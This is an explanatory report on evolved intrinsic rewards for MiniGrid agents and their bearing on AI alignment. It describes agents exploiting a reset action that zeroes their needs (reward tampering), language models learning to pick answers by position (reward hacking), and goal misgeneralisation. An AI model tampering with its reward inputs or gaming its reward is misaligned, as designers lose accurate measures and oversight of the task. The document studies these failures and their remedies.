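The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys and doors. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven window of the grid. In DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In UnlockPickup, it must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The designer's reward is 0 until the agent succeeds, and then 1 − 0.9 · t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T is the time limit.

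Metoyer adds a term that imitates bodily needs, much like Hull's drives. The agent has four needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode (one attempt at the task) at 0.5. Each need belongs to an event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling a door or box. The event lowers its need by a fixed amount, the relief, and a need can also rise slightly at each step. The four needs h₁ to h₄ and their weights determine the drive:

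V(h) = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

At each step the agent receives

agent's reward = designer's reward + V(needs before) − V(needs after)

so it gains when the drive falls and loses when the drive rises. The search sets a weight, a relief and a rate of rise for each event, twelve numbers in all. Weights can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the search could also have punished any of these events. This is the reward that won the main search:

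| Event | Weight | Relief | Rise per step | Reward for the first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every relief is above 0.5, so one event reduces its need to 0. The first pickup takes the need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles never rise again, so only the first of each earns anything in an episode. The need for new views rises again, but it takes 258 steps to fill. A new view after ten steps without one earns less than 0.001.

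All four events are secondary goals, because fitness counts only success at the task. The large reward for dropping things makes some sense, because an agent can carry only one object and in UnlockPickup has to put down the key before it can take the box. But the weight may be partly accidental, since among rewards that Metoyer drew at random, those with a positive weight on dropping had lower average fitness than those with a negative one.

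### Two searches and some lucky scores

Metoyer ran two searches with 120 candidates each, where a candidate is a list of numbers. The first, CMA-ES, draws ten candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best, and repeats this for twelve generations. The second, a random search, draws all 120 without using the scores of earlier candidates to guide later draws.

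To score a candidate, Metoyer trained three new PPO agents on each of the two tasks, for about two million steps each. An agent's fitness is the area under its learning curve, which is its average success rate over all of training. An agent that learns quickly and then almost always succeeds scores close to 1. The 240 candidates required 1,440 training runs. Metoyer then retested the best three from each search with ten new agents per task, which brought the total to 1,560 runs, or about 3.1 billion steps. The computing cost about 22 dollars.

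| Search | Score in the search | Score in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, all three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three random ones, but in the retest they all scored lower. Luck probably explains part of this reversal, because each score in the search came from only three agents per task. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in tuning machine-learning settings, where aggressive optimisation of noisy scores can select a setting that does worse on new data. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends testing with different random seeds from those used for tuning, as Metoyer's retest did. A seed is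 a number that fixes the chance events in a run.

Luck doesn't explain why the random finalists improved, since selection should have inflated their earlier scores too. Metoyer retested the two groups on different seeds, and the random group may have had easier ones, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the rewards themselves.

Noise can also misdirect the search itself, because CMA-ES uses the scores to choose which candidates to try next. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) lists three remedies: scoring candidates more than once, adapting the population size, and adapting the learning rate. Metoyer rescored only the finalists and kept the population at ten.

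Each search's best reward in the retest went on to a final test with 20 new agents per task. The test found no reliable difference between these rewards on the two search tasks. Metoyer suggests that only four choices may have mattered much: positive weights on pickups and on toggles, and a need for each that never rises again. If each choice has an even chance of being right, one random list in 16 gets all four, so 120 lists should include seven or eight. This explanation is untested, and one run of each search can't show which method is better in general.

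### A third task with a key and a door

The search did not use the third task, KeyCorridorS3R2. In this task, the agent has to open the door to a side room, fetch the key inside, unlock another door and pick up a ball. The table gives the average area under the learning curve for 20 agents. An agent counts as solving the task if its success rate averaged at least 90 per cent at the end of training.

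| Added reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor | Agents that solved KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Best of random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 |
| Best of CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 |

In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward had a larger area than any agent with the novelty bonus or with the designer's reward alone. The search did not guarantee this result, because the guarantee for an optimal reward applies only to the environments used in the search.

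However, the new task is fairly similar to the old ones. All three involve picking up a key and opening a door, which the searched reward encourages directly, so a task without keys or doors would have been a harder test. The two baselines also hardly learned KeyCorridor, so beating them by a wide margin is less impressive than it looks.

The hand-designed reward is a stronger baseline. It comes from an earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), and works in the same way, with one need each for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. In KeyCorridor, it counts only picking up the key and opening the door that was locked at the start, so its designer has in effect told the agent which events matter. In UnlockPickup, where it rewards any pickup and any change to a door, it did much worse than the searched reward.

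Metoyer suggests that the searched reward runs out too early in KeyCorridor. The first door the agent opens uses up the need for toggling, and this may be the side room's door. After that, nothing draws the agent to the locked door. The hand-designed reward keeps attracting the agent until the locked door opens. But the two rewards differ both in the events they count and in whether the need for opening doors rises again, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

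### A button that satisfies every need

MiniGrid agents have an action called "done" that does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer turned it into a reset that sets all four needs to zero, then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward. Since every need starts at 0.5, a press on the first step earns

0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.25 × 2.558 ≈ 0.64

The agent gets this reward immediately, without needing a key, door or plan. It could earn the same amount by seeing a new view and then picking up, dropping and toggling something, but this takes an untrained agent longer.

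The press also removes the reward for making progress. Once the needs for pickups, drops and toggles are at zero, they stay there for the rest of the episode. Until the agent completes the task, it then earns nothing for using the key or the door, and only a little from the need for new views, which rises slowly.

Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), call this kind of exploit tampering with the reward function's input. The agent leaves the reward function unchanged but alters the information the function uses. Here, the function still correctly rewards a fall in the needs, but the reset lowers them without the events they were supposed to track.

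| DoorKey agents with the CMA-ES reward | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average area under the learning curve | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Evolved reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Steps spent on "done" at the end of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the positive payoff of 0.64. With the reset, agents did worse than those with only the designer's reward, whose average area was 0.286. That comparison is less certain, because the two groups used different seeds and Metoyer had not registered a test for it. The areas of the agents with only the designer's reward also varied so much that 0.15 is only about twice the standard error of their average.

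It is also doubtful that the agents learned to seek out the reset. At the end of training they pressed it about 39 times per episode, but their episodes were long because they usually failed. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14.3 per cent of steps, almost twice as often as these agents did. Their choices were also still close to random overall. The number of presses is therefore weak evidence that the agents had made the reset their goal, although the drop in the area under the learning curve is good evidence that the reset prevented learning.

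### Almost a shaping term

Without discounting, the evolved rewards of an episode add up to

V(needs at the start) − V(needs at the end)

because the drives in between cancel out, as the potentials do in a shaping term. With these weights the agent can never collect more than 0.64 in an episode. But the searched reward differs from a shaping term in two ways.

The agent discounts future rewards, with γ = 0.99. A true shaping term with potential −V would be V(needs before) − γV(needs after). Metoyer's reward leaves out the γ, so at each step it is lower than the shaping term by one per cent of the remaining drive. This acts as a small penalty on every step while the agent has unmet needs. At the starting drive of 0.64, the penalty is 0.0064 per step.

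If we ignore the slow rise in the need for new views, an agent that presses the reset on its first step gets a return of 0.64 from the evolved term. If it waits for 100 steps and then presses, it gets only 0.64 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.23. With a true shaping term, it would also receive 0.0064 on each step it waited, which would exactly make up for the delay. Metoyer's reward therefore gives the agent an incentive to satisfy its needs early, and learning can't remove that incentive.

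The other difference is that Metoyer's reward makes no adjustment for needs left over at the end of an episode. Suppose two agents both fail at DoorKey. One finishes with all its needs at zero and has collected 0.64, while the other finishes with its needs still at 0.5 and has collected nothing. The usual remedy, setting the potential to zero at the last step, would give the second agent the missing 0.64, and without discounting the two totals would be equal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives a reason why a designer might prefer to leave the remedy out. In a task with a single rewarded goal, the remedy gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came. Leaving it out has a stronger effect on learning but gives up the guarantee about the best policy.

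### When the agent fails by its own reward

The added reward isn't a true shaping term, so the best behaviour could be to press the button and ignore the task. Metoyer examined this possibility for the hand-designed reward in the earlier paper. That reward's three needs each have a weight of 1, so its starting drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that never solves the task therefore has a return of at most 0.75, however often it presses the reset.

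Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 DoorKey layouts, which took 9 to 26 steps, and calculated its return. At the two rates of rise used in the DoorKey reset experiments, the shortest path alone always had a return of at least 1.18. An agent that pressed the reset once or twice and also solved the task could get at least 1.46. The best behaviour includes brief tampering but still solves the task.

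Under the searched reward, an agent that presses the reset and reaches the goal 26 steps later gets 0.64 from the reset and, after discounting, about 0.74 from the designer's reward. Its return of about 1.38 is more than twice the 0.64 an agent can get without reaching the goal.

PPO agents nevertheless did not find this behaviour. With the hand-designed reward, 71 of 80 agents solved DoorKey without the reset, but only 2 of 80 solved it with the reset. In an easier version of KeyCorridor, the number that succeeded fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. The trained agents had returns of about 0.7 in DoorKey, less than half of what they could have earned, so they failed by their own reward as well as the designer's.

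The behaviour of Metoyer's agents differs from that of the agent that starved beside an empty box, which was maximising its reward correctly. It also differs from well-known failures of novelty bonuses that have no fixed limit. *Minding Motivation* (2025) mentions game-playing agents that stayed beside deadly hazards because those moments were rare and so earned a bonus, behaviour called "dancing with skulls". Metoyer's agents lost reward by abandoning their task, whereas an agent with an unlimited bonus can gain reward that way.

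Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that presses buttons at random hits the reset about once every seven steps, so its needs stay low and it collects most of the available 0.75 before it has learned anything. Small rewards for well-timed presses are then frequent, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare. PPO, as Metoyer used it, also rescales its learning signals within each small batch of experience, which may let the frequent rewards outweigh the rare one.

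Records from training fit this account. Half of the agents with the reset had reached the goal at least once within about 27,000 of the two million training steps, so they did not fail because they never found it. At the end of training, they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Most had never learned the task, so they did not learn it and then abandon it for the button.

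A guarantee about the best policy therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will learn that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same point about true shaping terms. It cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in neural-network agents, although in theory the constant doesn't change the best policy. So correcting the discount and the leftover needs would restore the guarantee, but might not restore learning.

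The claim that solving the task remained optimal is also limited, because it rests on a calculation Metoyer made after the experiments, for a sample of layouts, and as if the agent could see the whole grid. All the experiments used the same learning algorithm with nearly the same settings. Different settings, particularly for how randomly the agent acts, might have prevented the collapse.

### Putting the exploit into the search

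Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur in its environments, and recommends that designers build into those environments any exploits they can anticipate. No agent in the search had a reset, so the search could not select for or against a reward based on its response to the reset.

The search may have removed another exploit because agents could use it while the search was running. When the needs of the hand-designed reward rose quickly, many DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. Agents could also do this during the search whenever a candidate reward let the need for pickups rise again. Candidates in which this need did not rise again averaged a fitness of 0.338, compared with 0.156 for the others, and it does not rise again in the winning reward. These results fit that explanation, but the candidates also differed in other ways.

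The set of rewards that Metoyer searched also contains some that resist the reset. Take a weight of 0.6 on pickups, 0.4 on toggles, −1 on drops and 0 on new views, with a relief of 0 for drops and no needs that rise. These numbers are invented. The first pickup still earns 0.15 and the first toggle 0.10, while dropping something earns and costs nothing. But pressing the reset at the start earns

0.25 × (0.6 + 0.4 − 1) = 0

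and pressing it after a pickup costs the agent 0.15. The negative weight acts as a counterweight that only the reset can remove. A search that included the reset could find a reward like this one, though whether agents would learn well from it is another matter.

The same reward would fail against a slightly different exploit. An action that emptied only the need for pickups would earn 0.15 without affecting the counterweight. A faulty sensor that registered a pickup when none had happened would have the same effect. Including one exploit therefore protects against that exploit and perhaps very similar ones.

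A search can also miss an exploit that appears too rarely in its environments. If agents had the reset in only one run in twenty, a collapse as large as the one Metoyer measured would lower a candidate's average score by 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.035. The scores of the CMA-ES finalists changed by between 0.096 and 0.179 when Metoyer retested them, so a search this noisy could easily miss a drop of 0.035. The designer would have to include the exploit more often than it is likely to occur, or reject any candidate that fails badly in the runs that contain it.

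Metoyer also recommends searching on more varied tasks, with several doors and with objects that serve no purpose. This might have produced a reward that doesn't run out at the first door in KeyCorridor. More varied tasks would not have helped against the reset, which gives the same amount of reward whatever the room looks like.

A designer who has thought of the reset can also penalize its use directly. In the earlier paper, Metoyer penalized agents that had the hand-designed reward each time they pressed the reset. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 agents solved DoorKey, but with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 did, although Metoyer had predicted that most would still fail. Adding a penalty takes much less work than running a new search, but like the search it works only for an exploit that someone has foreseen.

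## What evolved rewards imply for AI alignment

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, is mostly concerned with failures that nobody foresaw. One of its central arguments starts from a process very like the search for a reward function:

1. An outer process selects agents by the designer's measure, in a limited set of environments.
2. It keeps whatever scores well there, for whatever reason.
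3. This can include goals that the measure never mentions.
4. In new conditions, those goals can pull the agent away from what the measure counts.

If all four premises hold, designers can choose the right measure, optimise it successfully, and still get an agent that works towards something else.

The first premise is true of any search for a reward function. The second has good support. In the hungry–thirsty world, for example, the winning reward function gave its largest value to being thirsty after a meal. That value hardly affected fitness, but the search selected it along with other values that did. The small worlds also support the third premise, since agents ate more when they were also rewarded for opening boxes or for drinking. But the experimenters had included those goals among the options the search could select, so it is unclear how often such goals would arise without that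 help.

Evolved rewards provide the least evidence for the fourth premise. The agent that starves beside an empty box comes from a calculation. Singh and colleagues' agents kept opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, but there was no food anywhere, so they missed none by doing this. Metoyer's reset stopped most agents from learning their task, but those agents also scored poorly on their own reward, so they were not competently pursuing the wrong goal. Running the test for a separate goal on these agents, with empty boxes and food elsewhere, and counting how often they missed food would provide direct evidence.

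### Inner misalignment

The usual terms for this problem come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

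Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well on a base objective, such as expected reward. If the resulting network also chooses its actions by searching through plans, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the standard it uses to compare plans is its mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while outer misalignment is a mismatch between the base objective and what the designers want.

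Suppose a network trains in mazes where every door is red and learns to seek red things instead of doors, as in Turner's example of the red object. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will skilfully find its way to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network pseudo-aligned.

They write the relation between the two levels as

θ* = arg max 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

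Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy that scores highest on the network's mesa-objective. The optimal reward problem has the same form, with the reward function r in place of θ, fitness in place of O_base, and the agent's return in place of O_mesa. In both, the upper-level objective depends only on the resulting behaviour. The second half of the formula is an idealisation, since a Q-learning agent early in its life is far from the best policy for its reward.

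Some of their examples closely resemble evolved rewards. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will keep a room clean until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. The agent that lets an empty box shut so that it can open the box again behaves similarly. Their explanation for such objectives also resembles Samuelson and Swinkels's account of why eating is pleasant. Training can determine in advance which activities usually help, so the network doesn't have to work it out each time. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

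However, a search for reward functions does not fit these definitions exactly. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which one process designs another process that does the training, and they set meta-optimization aside. Strictly, the search over rewards is a meta-optimizer, Q-learning is the base optimizer, and the evolved reward is its base objective. A reward for opening boxes is then a case of outer misalignment. Yet they also describe natural selection as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers, which would make the same mismatch an inner one. The classification depends on whether one counts the search over rewards or Q-learning as training.

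A more practical difference is that people can read an evolved reward. When the reward is a short list of numbers, like the winning one in the world with boxes, a designer can calculate whether an agent would get more reward by playing with a box than by eating, and can change the reward if so. Metoyer predicted the effect of the reset this way. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in the optimization algorithm by hand and searching only for the objective could remove some sources of misalignment, because designers could then specify or train the objective directly. The agents on the grid are built this way.

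A trained network has no such list. Its objective, if it has one, is implicit in its weights, so people have to infer it from behaviour, and behaviour during training may not be enough to identify it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always lights a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed, when nothing else lights the lamp. An agent whose objective is to press the button will act identically to one whose objective is to light the lamp.

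Evolved rewards become harder to interpret as they get larger. Wang and colleagues could only tentatively interpret a reward network with two hidden units. Reading a reward function can show whether the reward differs from fitness, but not whether a neural network trained on it has come to pursue something other than what the function rewards.

### Is human evolution a guide to training?

Human evolution is the usual example for this argument. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people want food, sex and company for their own sake, and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example but call it "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

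Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is not evidence for the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities. Much of the argument also applies to goals. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then takes one small step, and death erases everything the brain learned except what culture has passed on. AI developers would have little reason to use their computing power this way. They put most of it into training one large network, which they adjust directly.

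Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people on the savannah and then deployed them in cities. A person alive today has a new brain that learned in modern conditions from birth. The two environments therefore correspond to two separate training runs, so comparing them can't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

Alex Turner adds a reason why evolution in particular would miss its target. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will form a concept of a tree during training, but the programmer can't predict where in the network it will be, and so can't write code that rewards it. The genome has the same difficulty with a concept such as death. It can wire a simple face detector to the nerves from the eye, because those are in a predictable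 place. But an abstract concept may form in different places in different brains, as the brains of people born blind suggest. Turner estimates about a 3 per cent chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events of this kind.

The differences between natural selection and gradient training make a strong case against drawing lessons for AI alignment from evolution. Natural selection could set only simple rewards and learning rules, and each brain had to learn the rest. It could not reward the thought of genetic fitness or correct a person who acted against their fitness. Gradient training changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour at every update. People may therefore be indifferent to their genes because evolution's tools were crude, and a developer with better tools may not get the same result.

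Singh and colleagues' experiments are a fair model of natural selection, but a poor one of how developers usually train a large network. Each agent began with a blank table and was deleted after one life, and the search took millions of learning steps to test a single reward function. The search could attach rewards only to inputs that the agent was sure to have, such as hunger or the state of a box. The contrast between selection and training is not complete, though, because in population-based training an agent's learning survives from one step of selection to the next.

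### Replies to the critics

Quintin Pope holds that if we understand the mechanism behind the human case, and AI training lacks it, we have no reason to cite evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would make us discard almost every argument from past cases, since most of them have causes that we partly understand and that differ from those of the new case. This is a fair objection to Pope's strongest wording, but it doesn't make the human case evidence about how often trained networks acquire unwanted goals.

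Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the difference between genes and gradients but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so selection had to favour simple solutions, such as making people look like good friends by making them care about their friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns of conversation, so it relies less on this shortcut. It could produce a system that behaves like a friend in training without caring about anyone. If this is right, better training tools make it easier to get the rewarded behaviour, but not necessarily the motive behind it.

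Others dispute Turner's account of what a genome can do. One commenter on his essay argues that animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had large brains. The newer parts of the brain learned to predict signals from these circuits, so that just thinking of a dangerous stranger now sets off the bodily response. Another commenter points to imprinting, in which a chick's inborn circuitry picks out something large that moves and stays nearby, nearly always a parent, and the chick then learns what that parent looks like. Turner agrees that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asks for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. He says imprinting isn't such evidence, because a chick can see its parent.

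Whichever account of the mechanism is right, imprinting fails in the way the fourth premise describes. A chick that first meets a human or a glider will follow that instead of its mother. The inborn rule depends on a regularity in the chick's normal surroundings and fails when that regularity is absent.

Some critics deny that the human case was a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* notes that human intelligence enormously increased the number of copies of human genes, which is the measure of success under selection. *The evolution argument sucks* adds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive in 2026, because people's other drives helped their children survive. The experiments on evolved rewards support that second point, since a reward for opening boxes led agents to eat more. But selection favors a secondary goal because it was useful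 in the past, which doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as a closer comparison than natural evolution, since breeders, like developers, choose what they select for. A search for reward functions resembles breeding in that the designer picks the fitness function and the test environments, but the next generation inherits only a reward and has to learn everything else.

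The critics seem right that people's attitude to their genes is weak evidence about AI training, but none of the four premises is about genes. Gradient descent corrects behaviour directly, which is a good reason to expect good behaviour in training, but the fourth premise is about behaviour outside training. Experiments on trained networks are better evidence about that than evolution is.

### Networks that learned the wrong goal

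Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2022. In one of them, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents ignored it and went skilfully to where it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The report contrasts this with goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a faulty goal. The reward in the coin experiment was correct, because agents received it for reaching the coin.

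Another of their experiments comes closer to a secondary goal. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that in test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys, although half were useless. Like the agents that opened empty boxes, they kept doing something that no longer served its original purpose. But no one had added a reward for keys, so nobody could have found this learned interest by reading the reward function.

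The most direct recent evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed with every attempt. An agent gained 1 for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one shape for 3 million steps. Another 96 then trained for 3 million more steps on a second target. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

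They first asked whether the agents had consistent preferences at all. If they did, it should be possible to give each object a score such that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If three objects had scores of 2, 1 and 0, an agent would choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right in about 90 per cent of cases. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had only ever had one object to find.

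The agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first target, such as its shape, after the second stage of training, even when the second target did not share them. Features common to both targets became more attractive and limited how much the agents learned to value new ones. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a black cross would learn to value crosses strongly and blackness only a little. Reversing the order of two such targets could change the final preferences considerably.

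This is good evidence that training can leave a network with goals that its current reward doesn't reinforce, but not that the network resists correction. In these 108 cases, the second-stage mazes contained only the new target, so keeping its old preferences didn't reduce an agent's reward, and training put no pressure on the agent to lose them. Evolved rewards contain harmless leftovers for the same reason. Brown and Young also modelled an agent's values as a few numbers that change during training in whatever direction earns more reward. This simple model predicted the preferences well, even for types of training it had not been fitted to. If such methods worked for larger systems, developers could estimate a network's goals from its training history, but so far they have only worked for preferences between shapes in a maze.

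Language models show related behaviour. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every question, yet the models learned to choose by position. Sometimes a model's written reasoning supported the right answer, but the model still chose A. The models also shifted towards choosing by position on kinds of questions that were not in their training.

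*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and succeeded every time. In a variant where the key had no use, its presence still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent's instructions gave it no reason to seek a key, so this too looks like a means that has become attractive in itself, though being distracted by a key is a much weaker effect than abandoning the task for one.

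### Rewards as evidence about what the designer wants

All of these failures appeared outside the conditions of training. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to allow for this, which they called inverse reward design. The agent doesn't take its written reward function literally. It treats the function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind:

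P(aim | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | aim) · P(aim)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is high if agents with the written reward would serve that aim well in the training environments, because a sensible designer would then be likely to write that reward.

Suppose a designer rewards an agent for opening boxes, and opening any box in the training worlds gives the agent food. The designer may want the boxes open or may want the agent to get food. The reward serves both aims equally well in training, so it isn't evidence for one over the other, though it is strong evidence against a third possibility, that the designer wants the boxes kept shut. Now suppose the agent finds an empty box and a full one slightly farther away. An agent that takes the reward literally would choose the empty box because it is nearer. An agent that is unsure of the designer's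 aim has reason to walk to the full box, since opening it serves both likely aims.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) suggests bringing this idea into evolutionary search. A system that recognised an unfamiliar situation could ask a person for guidance or hand control to a policy known to be safe. An agent with an evolved reward could also ignore the evolved term wherever the search had not tested it, because the designer knows the fitness function and usually has a plain reward for the task. Metoyer's reset emptied four needs in a single step, which no action in the search could do, so a monitor for unfamiliar situations might have withheld the reward of 0.64. But the third task was also unfamiliar, and the evolved reward helped there. A monitor that withheld the evolved reward in every new situation would lose much of the reward's benefit.

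A designer can also change how the search combines its results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training aim, maximising the average result, with minimising the largest expected regret. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in an environment. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average result, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In tests on grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy they were designed to find.

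The optimal reward problem uses the average. In the earlier example with an open grid and a maze, the two rules can choose differently:

| Reward function | Regret in open grid | Regret in maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Meals plus bonus | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Regret here means meals lost compared with the better of the two rewards. Minimising the largest regret selects the reward with the bonus however common each kind of world is, whereas choosing by the average selects the reward for meals alone when four in five worlds are open grids. Minimising the largest regret would also prevent a rare exploit from being hidden by the average, provided another candidate reward could handle it. However, the proof covers trained policies and would need to be extended to a search for reward functions. Neither rule accounts for environments that the designer left out.

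### Safety problems in evolutionary search

Lehman examines five safety problems from a list by Dario Amodei and colleagues: robustness to new conditions, reward hacking, harmful side effects, oversight that requires too many resources, and unsafe exploration. These problems concern both the outer search and the agents it produces.

Reward hacking in an evolutionary search happens when the search produces agents that score well on the fitness function without doing what the designer wanted. When Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, early versions of his fitness function rewarded forward motion, and he got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. A fitness function that counts meals eaten on a grid leaves little room for reward hacking. For most real tasks, the fitness function would be an imperfect measure of what people want, and an evolved reward would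 inherit its faults and could add others.

Side effects are harms that the fitness function doesn't count, such as a robot knocking over a vase on the way to its destination. Lehman observes that researchers usually build simulated worlds containing only what the task requires, so there is nothing else to damage. When a fitness function goes wrong, researchers tend to fix it before the main experiment and leave the failure out of their papers. The literature therefore probably makes evolutionary search look safer than it is.

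Human oversight takes a lot of time when every candidate reward needs many lives. A search that tests 2,000 candidates in 200 environments produces 400,000 lives, and judging each for one minute would take a person nearly 6,700 hours. Designers will therefore rely on quick automatic measures, which are the easiest to exploit. Lehman suggests having people judge a small sample and training a model to predict their judgements for the rest.

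Safe exploration would matter if the search took place in the real world. Each candidate reward must be tested on untrained robots, which may damage something before they learn not to. A small mutation can also turn a good reward into a bad one. Lehman notes that nature has partly solved the problem of safe exploration within a lifetime by combining curiosity with fear. An outer search could select for both, but only if it tested candidates in worlds that contain dangers.

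Evolution could also help with failures that nobody foresees. Lehman proposes using it to produce many different situations in which a trained system fails. Researchers have already evolved images that a vision network confidently misidentifies. A second search could look for worlds in which agents with an evolved reward do badly, and designers could add those worlds to the first search. If the simulator allowed actions to change the agent's needs directly, the second search might discover something like the reset without anyone having thought of it.
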